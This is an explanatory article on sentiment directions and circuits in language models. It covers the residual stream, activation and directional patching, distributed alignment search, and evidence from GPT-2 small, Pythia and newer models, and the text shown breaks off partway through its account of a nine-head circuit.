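# Single directions for sentiment and other concepts in language models, and how they relate to circuits

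## Directions, circuits and the experiments that test them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out what those numbers stand for and how the model computes with them. Researchers in this field describe their findings in terms of directions or circuits. A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations that stands for a concept, such as positive versus negative sentiment. A circuit is the set of model components that carry out a task, together with the connections between them.

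Researchers find directions and circuits through different kinds of search. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, gave models unfinished film reviews and found one direction that largely controls whether the next word is positive or negative. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, instead looked for the components that GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced most of the computation to 26 attention heads.

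### The residual stream

Both studies concern transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and then passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several attention heads, and after it a feed-forward block, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), made up of neurons. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. The running total at a token position is the residual stream:

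x = embedding + (outputs of all earlier heads) + (outputs of all earlier MLPs)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and writes to it by adding a vector, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

This is why components can communicate through directions. An MLP neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with x, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of a fixed output vector to the stream. If its input weights point along a direction d, then the neuron responds to the projection d·x, which measures how far x lies along d. In that sense it reads d. A component writes d when its own output has a projection onto d. And since x is a sum, its projection is a sum too:

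d·x = d·(embedding) + d·(output of component 1) + d·(output of component 2) + …

So once researchers have a direction, they can list how much each head and each MLP contributed to it on a given prompt. (One complication is layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of it into the neighbouring weights, which leaves a scale factor that varies with the input.)

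The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. Components also have to share the space. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, Elhage and colleagues count about 100 neurons in earlier layers for every dimension of the stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found that in two language models, earlier layers write features into subspaces of only a few dimensions, and later layers read them out.

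Attention heads need a little more detail, because they alone move information from one token position to another. At position i, a head compares a query vector computed from that position with a key vector from each position up to i, which yields the attention scores. A softmax turns the scores into weights A(i, j) that add up to one. The head also computes a value vector v(j) at every position, and its output is

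h(i) = W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) v(j)

where W_O is the head's output matrix. The scores settle where the head reads, and the value vectors are the content it moves. A direction can affect a head by either route: it may change which position the head attends to, or it may change what the head picks up from a position that it would have attended to anyway. To tell these apart, Tigges and colleagues sometimes hold the attention weights fixed at their original values while they intervene on something earlier. Whatever effect remains cannot have come from a change in where the heads look.

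### The linear representation hypothesis

An additive stream allows concepts to be represented as directions but doesn't guarantee that they are. The linear representation hypothesis claims that neural networks do represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers one formulation, in which an activation h is the sum of one vector for each concept present, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. Projecting h onto c₁ then recovers the first concept cleanly only if the other vectors are close to perpendicular to c₁.

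Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Their paper, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, criticizes most of this work for never stating a claim that evidence could refute. It adopts Smith's (2024) distinction between a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. The strong version holds that networks represent all features as directions. It looks false because, for example, there is evidence that transformers arrange the days of the week on a circle. The weak version holds that some features are directions. No counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of them.

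Their remedy is to limit the claim to one feature, in one model, at one place in the network, on one set of inputs. These details can change the result. In a small GPT trained on records of Othello games, linear classifiers could tell black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99%. Someone who tested only the black and white labels would have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

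### Interventions on activations

To find out whether an activation matters, researchers change it and watch the output. The standard method is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt, the source, and saves its activations. She then runs the model on the second prompt, the destination, but replaces one activation with the saved one and lets the model compute the rest from there. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced activation carried information about the landmark. The choice of source prompt determines what the experiment can detect. If the source were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the experimenter would find activations that carry the prompt's language, but none that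 carry the landmark.

The result of copying an activation also depends on which prompt it comes from. Copying from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs that activation. For example, if a component C is active only when A and B both are, restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B still has the wrong value, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C is active when either A or B is, restoring A alone restores the behaviour and corrupting A alone has no effect.

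The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct token minus its score for the wrong one, before the scores are converted to probabilities. When many words would fit, Tigges and colleagues average over a set of positive words and a set of negative ones. They also report a cruder measure, the share of prompts on which the difference changes sign. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities because it is close to linear in the residual stream, so each component adds its own amount. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Apart from the final layer normalisation, the logit difference is a projection of the final residual stream onto the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. Its weakness is that it also rises when the wrong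 answer merely becomes less likely, so a patch that damages the model broadly can look like one that restores the behaviour.

Patching a whole activation transfers everything in it. Directional patching transfers a single number, the projection onto one direction, and leaves the rest of the activation alone. With a for the destination activation, s for the source activation and d for the unit vector, the formula that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give amounts to

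a′ = a + (d·s − d·a) d

Directional ablation removes the activation's projection onto the direction, a′ = a − (d·a) d, or sets it to its average m over some set of prompts, a′ = a + (m − d·a) d. Using the average is often better because zero is arbitrary and later components may depend on the projection's usual value as a constant. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction while the model runs, a′ = a + αd.

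A two-dimensional example shows what these operations do. The activation is a = (3, 1) and the direction is d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection of a onto d is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). If the projection on the source prompt is −1, directional patching adds −3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (0.84, −1.88). The last two columns of the table show the input that two imaginary neurons, with input weights (0.8, −0.6) and (1, 0), would receive.

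| Intervention | New activation | New projection | Neuron (0.8, −0.6) | Neuron (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Ablation to zero | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | 1.8 | 1.44 |
| Ablation to an average of 0.5 | (1.74, −0.68) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.74 |
| Patching in a projection of −1 | (0.84, −1.88) | −1 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| Steering with α = 2 | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

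Suppose d is the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a two-dimensional example. A neuron with weights (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to d, so an intervention along d doesn't change its input. A neuron with weights (1, 0) is at about 53 degrees to d, so every intervention along d changes its input, even though nobody would describe it as a detector for d. In a real model, with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, many components overlap slightly with any given direction, and an intervention along that direction changes the input to all of them.

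### How researchers find a direction

The search usually starts from two classes of prompts, P and N, that differ in the concept of interest, such as positive and negative reviews. For each prompt x, the researcher records the activation a(x) at one layer and one token position. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the sentiment study, compared several methods, including the four below. In the formulas, ∝ means "equal after rescaling to length one".

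Difference in means subtracts one class average from the other:

d ∝ (1/|P|) Σ_{x∈P} a(x) − (1/|N|) Σ_{x∈N} a(x)

k-means clustering, with k = 2, does without labels. The algorithm divides the activations into two groups so that each lies nearest the centre of its own group, and the direction runs from one centre to the other, d ∝ c₁ − c₀. Nothing forces the two groups to match the concept, so the researcher has to check afterwards that they do.

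A logistic-regression probe is a classifier that estimates the probability that a prompt belongs to P:

Pr(x ∈ P) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·a(x))), with d = w/‖w‖

Training adjusts the probe's weight vector w until the estimates fit the labels. The result can differ from the difference in means if the activations also vary a lot along an unrelated direction that isn't orthogonal to the concept's direction. Training then tilts w away from the unrelated direction to cancel the noise.

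These three methods look only at activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, looks at what the model does. The researcher first supposes that the network follows some simple algorithm with a named variable in it, and works out what answer the algorithm would give if that variable took its value from another input. Gradient descent then searches for the direction, or the subspace of several dimensions, whose patching makes the network give that answer. For one direction and two classes, the search solves

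θ = argmax_{‖θ‖=1} Σ_{(s,t)} [ logit(y_s) − logit(y_t) ]

where s is a source prompt from one class, t a destination prompt from the other, y_s and y_t are their correct answers, and the logits come from a run on t into which the experimenter has patched the projection onto θ from s. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

A toy network from the same paper shows why it helps to search over directions instead of testing individual neurons. The network has two inputs and two hidden neurons, and should answer "true" only if both inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each input has its own direction in the hidden layer, but each neuron mixes the two inputs. The network answers "true" when the hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives hidden values of (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first neuron's value from the run on (1,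 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false", although changing the first input to 1 should make it answer "true". Copying the value along the first input's direction instead changes the hidden values to (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88, so the network correctly answers "true".

DAS optimises a direction for its effect on the output, so a large effect on the training prompts is to be expected. Geiger and colleagues score a direction by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. This score is informative when it is measured on prompts that were not used in the search.

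### Circuits

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and neurons and whose edges are the interactions between them. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They point out that this is coarser than the definition Olah and colleagues used in 2020, in which the nodes were features, meaning directions. Stating a circuit under the older definition required naming directions, but when the nodes are whole heads, a circuit diagram can be complete without showing which vector travels along any of its edges.

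Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the edges. Ordinary patching of a head affects everything after it. Path patching replaces the head's output with its value from another prompt only along the direct route to a chosen receiver, so all the other heads still receive the original. It can therefore distinguish a case where A affects C through B from one where A affects C directly and B merely amplifies the signal, which ordinary patching cannot do. Wang and colleagues started at the output and found the heads with a large direct effect on the logit difference. They then worked backwards, looking for the heads that feed those.

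A circuit then has to do the task by itself. The researchers replace every component outside it with that component's average activation over a set of reference prompts. For the sentence about Mary and John, they took the averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the clue to the answer. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour is left. A common version of the score is

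faithfulness = (LD of circuit − LD of baseline) / (LD of full model − LD of baseline)

where LD is the logit difference and the baseline has everything at its average. If the full model scores 4, the baseline 0 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 75%. Wang and colleagues also ask whether the circuit is complete (it includes every component that the model uses for the task) and minimal (it includes no idle ones). Completeness is hard to establish because models have spare parts. Some heads do nothing for the task until another head is knocked out and then take over its job; Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this made up for about 70% of the lost effect. An experiment that removes one component at a time will therefore tend to understate what each contributes.

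### Three claims about a direction

Papers on directions often slide between three claims, and the evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

- Decoding: the projection onto d distinguishes inputs that have the concept from inputs that lack it.
- Control: changing the projection onto d changes the output in the way the concept predicts.
- Use: on ordinary inputs, with nobody intervening, the model arrives at its output by way of d.

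To test decoding, a researcher classifies new prompts by their projection onto d, without intervening on the model. The new prompts should preferably differ in kind from those used to find d. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but later components may not use it. Difference in means, k-means and probes can establish only decoding.

Directional patching and steering test whether a direction controls the model's output. Steering is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because a large enough α moves the activation further along d than any real text would. Tigges and colleagues are cautious about their own steering result for this reason. Directional patching inserts a value from a real prompt, but the model may never produce that value in combination with the rest of the activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations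 from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the activations for a class fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one point on the edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. The researchers also measured the displacement for three common methods, including patching along a mean difference and a version of DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural variation would explain. The displacement is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It is harmful when it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, because the output may then change as the researcher hoped, but for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works.

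Showing that a model uses a direction is much harder. Lee and colleagues, who separate the formation of a representation from its use, count a decodable direction as used if an intervention on it changes the output as predicted. That standard looks too low. Makelov and colleagues argue that a direction can meet it even when the model's ordinary computation doesn't use that direction. Directional ablation on ordinary prompts comes closer, since it tests whether the output depends on variation that was already there. But ablation also creates a new activation, and spare components can hide a real dependence. Researchers could settle the question by showing which components write d on ordinary inputs, which later components read it, and that the effect on the output runs through those components.

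But tracing that path means finding at least part of a circuit. DAS belongs to a family of methods that, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), start with a hypothesis about the algorithm and then search the activations for its variables. Wang and colleagues started with the components and then worked out what those components did. The first approach can find a direction without explaining what computes it, while the second can find a set of heads without explaining what they pass to one another. Researchers have looked for both directions and circuits in at least six cases: sentiment, subject number, the position of a name, truth, the choice between context and memory, and refusal. A direction identifies what a model encodes and a circuit identifies which components compute it, which raises the question of when the two describe the same mechanism.

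## Sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia: finding and testing the direction

In 2017, before the transformer was introduced, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported a "sentiment neuron" whose value tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They found it in an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an earlier kind of language model. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), later analysis suggested that emotional content is spread over many neurons. A neuron's value is a projection onto one coordinate axis, so a sentiment neuron is a special case of a sentiment direction. The axes of a transformer's residual stream have no special status, and the sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found there were spread over many coordinates.

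Most of the experiments used GPT-2 small, from 2019, and Pythia models, from 2023, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the researchers had to design a task simple enough for the weakest of them.

### Fitting the direction to film reviews

The task was to continue the text "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb always have the same sentiment, as in "incredible" and "enjoyed" or "horrible" and "hated". The researchers scored the answer by comparing the logits of five positive words (great, amazing, awesome, good, perfect) with those of five negative ones (terrible, awful, bad, horrible, disgusting).

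The paper uses 55 adjectives to fit the direction and another 30 to test it. Its text describes 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives for fitting, but the preprint's appendix lists 31 positive and 24 negative. All ten answer words are also on that list, so the model could complete some of the fitting prompts by repeating a word it had just read. The test adjectives avoid this problem, although several, such as "modern", "crisp" and "ancient", give little indication of whether a film is good.

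For each prompt, the researchers recorded each layer's residual stream at the adjective. The words before the adjective are the same in every prompt, so any difference between these activations comes from the adjective. The researchers then applied difference in means, k-means, logistic regression, DAS and principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores the labels and takes the direction along which the activations vary most.

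GPT-2 small has a 768-dimensional residual stream. With only 55 points in that many dimensions, a classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so the useful test is on new words. The two k-means clusters separated held-out adjectives and verbs with 100% accuracy at every layer from 1 to 9, although the algorithm had seen no verbs. Accuracy was lower on a different template, "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very", where it started at 50% (chance), rose to 84% at layer 6 and then declined.

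Tigges and colleagues also compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions' unit vectors. It is 100% if the directions are identical and 0% if they are perpendicular. The table gives the similarities for the first layer of five models.

| Model | DAS and k-means | DAS and logistic regression | k-means and logistic regression | Logistic regression and difference in means |
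| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 72.6% | 87.1% | 79.4% | 99.1% |
| Pythia-2.8b | 82.4% | 86.1% | 95.1% | 99.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 58.5% | 80.3% | 68.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 55.0% | 51.1% | 45.8% | 81.4% |
| StableLM-3B | 29.5% | 68.8% | 47.6% | 99.9% |

The researchers conclude that the methods all give noisy approximations of the same direction. In GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between these directions range from 73% to 99%, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 2.4% with any of them, so the agreement is certainly not due to chance. But a cosine of 73% corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees, and in StableLM-3B the DAS and k-means directions are 73 degrees apart. The claim fits GPT-2 and Pythia much better than it fits the other three models, at least at the first layer.

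### What the direction tracks in ordinary text

A direction fitted to film adjectives might separate positive from negative only among film adjectives. To check, the researchers projected tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, onto the k-means direction at the first layer of GPT-2 small. They divided the range of projections into 20 equal intervals, drew 20 tokens from each, and asked GPT-4 to label every token as positive, neutral or negative in context. Negative labels dominated at one end and positive labels at the other, with a wide band of neutral tokens between them.

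Tigges and colleagues then measured accuracy at the extremes, counting tokens with projections in the top 0.1% as positive and those in the bottom 0.1% as negative. The 2023 preprint reports accuracies from 78% for k-means to 89% for logistic regression. The 2024 version reports 81% to 91%, but it prints the same five figures for GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8b, so one of the two sets is probably an error. By either version's figures, the direction identifies sentiment well for these extreme tokens, which make up one in 500, but a moderate projection is much less informative. Tigges and colleagues interpret the broad neutral band as a sign of superposition, in which the model represents more features than the space has dimensions, so unrelated features also affect the projection.

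In Pythia, a direction fitted to English adjectives also gave plausible sentiment values for the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. It did so at intermediate layers but not at the first couple, perhaps because the tokenizer breaks French words into awkward pieces. The evidence is a page of coloured text that the researchers judged by eye, and they warn that such pictures can mislead. The paper names the model as Pythia-1.4b in one place and Pythia-2.8b in another.

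At the first layer, a sentiment direction might reflect little more than the sentiment of individual words, with "fail" on the negative side regardless of context. Negation can test this. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the projections of "fail" and "doubt" in GPT-2 small start out negative and become positive a few layers later, while that of "like" goes from positive to negative. The researchers wrote 27 examples of this kind and compared the projection at the negated word between the first and tenth layers.

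| Method | Examples in which the sign changed | Median size of the reversed projection, relative to the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |
| DAS | 96% | 107% |
| k-means | 96% | 69% |
| Difference in means | 89% | 45% |
| PCA | 78% | 44% |

Later layers therefore write to the direction, and what they write depends on context. The researchers give no figures for the same words without a negation, which would show how far the projection drifts across layers when nothing is negated. But a uniform drift could not raise the projection for "fail" and lower it for "like" in the same text. The choice of method matters more here than it did for classifying tokens. By the tenth layer, the DAS projection has typically reversed in full, while the difference-in-means projection has reversed by less than half. In both versions of the paper, the researchers suspect that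 MLP neurons play a large part in the reversal.

### Changing the projection in Pythia

Those tests all concern decoding. To test whether the direction also controls the model's output, Tigges and colleagues used directional patching in Pythia-1.4b. They filled the film-review template with adjectives they had not used to fit the direction, then swapped the projections onto it at the adjective and the verb between positive and negative prompts.

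They then tested the same directions on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of one-sentence film reviews in which people rated every phrase. They put each phrase into the frame "Review Text: …, Review Sentiment:" and compared the logits of "Positive" and "Negative". They dropped the 17% of phrases that the model misclassified, then paired phrases with the same number of tokens so that the sentiment words tended to fall at similar positions. This left 460 pairs.

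The table shows the average change in logit difference, scaled so that 50% means the difference falls to zero and 100% means it changes sign but keeps its size. It also shows the share of predictions that flipped.

| Direction | Template: change | Template: flips | Treebank: change | Treebank: flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS, 1 dimension | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 110.4% | 95.5% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
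| DAS, 3 dimensions | 110.2% | 95.5% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
| Difference in means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| k-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The DAS direction flipped every prediction on the template. It also flipped more than half of the predictions on the Treebank, even though DAS had learned it from 55 adjectives in a single sentence frame. A random direction had almost no effect.

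DAS outperforms the other methods on the Treebank, but by less than the flip counts suggest. It changed the logit difference about twice as much as k-means (47.0% against 22.1%) but flipped 3.6 times as many predictions. A prediction flips only when its logit difference crosses zero, which happens at 50% on this scale. About half of the examples pass that point when the average change is 47%, but most don't when it is 22%.

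Even a twofold difference may seem odd for vectors that are supposed to be so similar. The reason is that the direction enters into a patch twice. Suppose, as a simplification, that later layers respond linearly and read the activation through a vector r. If the source and destination activations differ by Δ, then patching along a direction d changes the output by

(d·Δ)(d·r)

The patch has a large effect only if the two activations differ along d and later layers also respond to d. Suppose d has cosine similarity c with θ, the direction that DAS found, and the rest of d is perpendicular to both Δ and r. The difference along d and the response to d are then each c times what they would be for θ, so the effect is c² times as large. In GPT-2 small, the DAS and k-means directions have a cosine similarity of 0.726, which gives c² = 0.53. If the cosine were the same in Pythia-1.4b, patching along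 the k-means direction should change the logit difference on the Treebank by about 0.53 times the 47.0% for DAS, or 25%. The measured change is 22.1%.

This check is rough, because the cosine comes from a different model and from the first layer. Still, the weaker results for k-means don't refute the claim that all the methods approximate one direction, because a noisy estimate of the right direction would lose about this much. Alternatively, DAS, the only method that optimises for the model's output, may have added a component that changes the answer without representing sentiment. The patching results fit both explanations, and Tigges and colleagues mention the danger that DAS overfits or produces unnatural activations.

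Adding dimensions to DAS made it worse on the Treebank, even though a two-dimensional subspace can contain the best single direction and so should do at least as well on the prompts used for the search. On the template, the single direction already fully reversed the logit difference. The extra dimensions had little left to capture about sentiment and could improve the training score only by fitting peculiarities of the 55 adjectives or the sentence frame. On the Treebank, those dimensions carry other differences between the two phrases, and patching copies these differences along with the sentiment. When the researchers varied the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small, more dimensions similarly improved the result on the film-review adjectives but not on a separate set of stories about a character's mood.

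They present this as support for a one-dimensional feature. It is good evidence that the template contains only one dimension that transfers. It says less about whether sentiment in general has only one, because DAS cannot discover a dimension along which its training prompts don't vary. (On the template itself, the fall from 100% to 95.5% is probably a single prompt. All the flip rates in that column are multiples of 1/22.)

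The researchers report each method's result at its best layer, which makes the headline numbers look better. Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers, so each figure is the highest of many scores, and different methods may have peaked at different layers. This can't explain the gap between DAS and a random direction, because the random direction had the same advantage and still flipped only 0.6%. But 53.5% is the result at the most favourable layer, and a layer picked in advance might well do worse. The best layers for the Treebank tended to be near the middle of the network. If the direction merely reflected the sentiment of individual words in the embedding, one would expect patching to work best at the first or last layer.

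The researchers also kept only the examples that the model already classified correctly. This makes flips easy to interpret, but the results don't show whether the projection is wrong when the model's answer is wrong, which would have been a useful test of whether the model relies on the projection.

The researchers also ablated the DAS direction in Pythia-2.8b, removing it at every token and layer while the model classified 2,000 long IMDB reviews, half of them positive. They again chose reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 86% of its advantage over chance.

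The drop in accuracy to 50% on this set is unlikely to reflect a shifted default answer, although a model that always answered "Positive" would get the same score. A similar ablation on the Treebank reduced accuracy to 62% and the average logit difference by 71%. A shifted default would raise the logit difference on one class by as much as it lowered it on the other, leaving the average about the same. Ablating random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

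This ablation is the best evidence in the study that the model uses the direction on ordinary text, since it requires no value from a contrasting prompt. But removing the direction at every layer is a drastic intervention, because it prevents any component from writing the direction again and blocks any other information the model carries along it.

### One direction or several

Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or only the main axis shared by several more specific ones. They suspect that the feature would split further. A model might, for example, represent the quality of a film and the mood of a character along different but overlapping directions. A search based on film adjectives would then find a direction near both. This could explain the lower success rate on the Treebank, but so could estimating a single direction from too few words.

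There is a further ambiguity that more data of the same kind could not resolve. A model could have one direction that runs from negative to positive, or it could have separate directions for positive and negative sentiment. The researchers found a direction that distinguishes emotionally charged words from neutral ones. Call it x, and call the sentiment direction y. One can then define

p = x + y and n = x − y

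where p is a direction for positive words and n a direction for negative ones. A word like "superb" lies along x + y, which is p, and a word like "awful" lies along x − y, which is n. Going back is just as easy, with x = (p + n)/2 and y = (p − n)/2. The two descriptions cover the same two-dimensional plane and fit the activations equally well. A comparison of positive with negative examples always returns the difference p − n, which is 2y, so it finds a bipolar direction whichever description one prefers.

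The descriptions might not be equivalent if different components computed p and n, or if the model computed them at different depths. Venkatesh (2026) claims in *Negative Before Positive* that the depths differ in Llama-3.2-1B and two Qwen2.5 models. He paired prompts such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" and "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today" with a neutral version in which the writer received an email, then patched activations from the emotional prompts into the neutral one, one layer at a time. The effect peaked 53–66% of the way through the network for good news and 14–27% of the way through for bad news.

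That result would favour two directions if it held up, but the measurement has problems. Five of the six words that stand for a negative response ("okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary" and "received") are roughly neutral, and only "sorry" fits bad news, so the score mostly measures how warm the reply is. Venkatesh also defines the effect of a patch as the change in this score and picks the layer where that change is largest. Bad news lowers the score, so unless he compared absolute sizes, this rule would select the layers where patching bad news changes the score least.

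### Newer and larger models

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined how much of sentiment a single direction leaves out. With help from GPT-4o, they wrote descriptions of 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, and expressed each outcome in eight ways, such as formally, casually or for a child. This gave 3,536 texts. In versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they subtracted the activation for the bad outcome from the activation for the good one and averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction.

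This direction was very stable. Its median cosine similarity with the average difference on new events was between 0.953 and 0.975. It accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of an individual difference, so 83–91% of the length remained after Du and colleagues removed it. The direction can match the average closely but account for much less of each individual difference because averaging cancels what is specific to one event or phrasing and keeps what the differences have in common.

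The good and bad versions of a text use different words, and much of the remainder must reflect that, so we shouldn't conclude that most of sentiment lies outside the direction. Some of the remainder has a pattern, since Du and colleagues could identify the tone and the intended audience from it better than with shuffled labels. They also extracted tone directions perpendicular to the sentiment direction and used them to steer Llama. The outputs matched the target tone better than the controls did in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and 98.7% kept the right sentiment. Because these interventions left the sentiment direction alone, they don't test whether it controls the model's answers. They suggest that the way a text expresses sentiment has its own directions, while positive versus negative is still largely shared. This is a mild version of the splitting that Tigges and colleagues expected.

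*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* describes a study by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who extracted 171 emotion vectors from Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. These vectors differed mainly in valence (how positive or negative an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). This suggests that a positive–negative axis also exists in a far more capable model than Pythia, but that fear and sadness differ in ways this axis doesn't capture.

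It is less clear whether newer models rely on such an axis to classify text. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) derived directions for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. A classifier that saw only a tweet's projections onto these directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89% and 91% accuracy, respectively. But when Khan and colleagues removed the space that the directions span, the models' own accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed a random space. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

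This result looks very different from the collapse in Pythia, but the experiments also differed. Khan and colleagues intervened at only one layer, so the models could still use sentiment information outside the removed space and write it back in later layers. They also scaled the removal so that it changed the activations no more than removing a random space did, which makes the comparison fairer but the expected effect smaller. Finally, they removed emotion directions, which overlap with the sentiment direction but may not contain all of it.

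A maze experiment shows more directly how control and use can differ. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B move through a maze described in text. At a fixed point, a wind carried it to a square that added or subtracted 15 points, and in half of the runs a message announced this in advance. They found a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones. This kind of valence may not be the same as sentiment in a text.

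When Li and colleagues steered the model along this direction in runs without an announcement, they changed 3.8% of its moves. Steps of the same length along eight other directions changed at most 1% each, so by that test the direction affects behaviour. A real announcement had a much larger effect, changing about 41% of moves before a bad outcome and 24% before a good one. If the model used the direction to respond to announcements, removing it should have made the model's behaviour after good and bad news more alike, but the measured difference barely fell, from 0.313 to 0.303.

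When they repeated the test with removal at three layers instead of one, the difference between the model's choices after good and bad news fell by 2%. In a copy of the model that they had trained on the maze with reinforcement learning, the same removal reduced the difference by 19%. A model's reliance on a valence direction can therefore change with further training, even when the direction was already present. Removing one direction destroyed most of Pythia-2.8b's ability to classify reviews, but this result may not carry over to newer models that have had much more reinforcement learning.

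## Sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia: the circuits and the summaries stored at commas and names

Removing the sentiment direction ruined Pythia-2.8b's ability to classify film reviews, but didn't show which components write or read sentiment. To find them, Tigges and colleagues traced nine attention heads that complete the film-review template in GPT-2 small, and part of a circuit in Pythia-2.8b that completes a story about two people. In both models, only some of the sentiment moves directly from words such as "horrible" or "hates" to the end of the text. Some heads first copy it to a later token with no sentiment of its own, such as a comma, a name or the word "movie", and other heads read it there. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif.

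### The nine-head circuit in GPT-2 small

The template is "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the model predicts the next word at the final "is". GPT-2 small has heads that attend from "is" to the adjective and the verb and convert their sentiment into a positive or negative answer. These heads alone would form the simplest circuit for the task, but GPT-2 small's circuit also includes others.

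To find them, Tigges and colleagues used path patching and worked backwards from the output, as Wang and colleagues had done for the sentence about Mary and John. Four heads reduced the logit difference by at least 5% when the researchers patched their direct path to the output: 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head. Both counts start at zero, so 11.9 would be in the last of the model's 12 layers.)

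They then checked which tokens each head reads. A head can attend strongly to a token but move almost nothing from it if the token's value vector is close to zero, so they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector. By this measure, heads 10.1 and 10.4 read mostly from the adjective and the verb, 8.5 reads mostly from the second "movie", and 9.2 reads from both the adjective and the second "movie".

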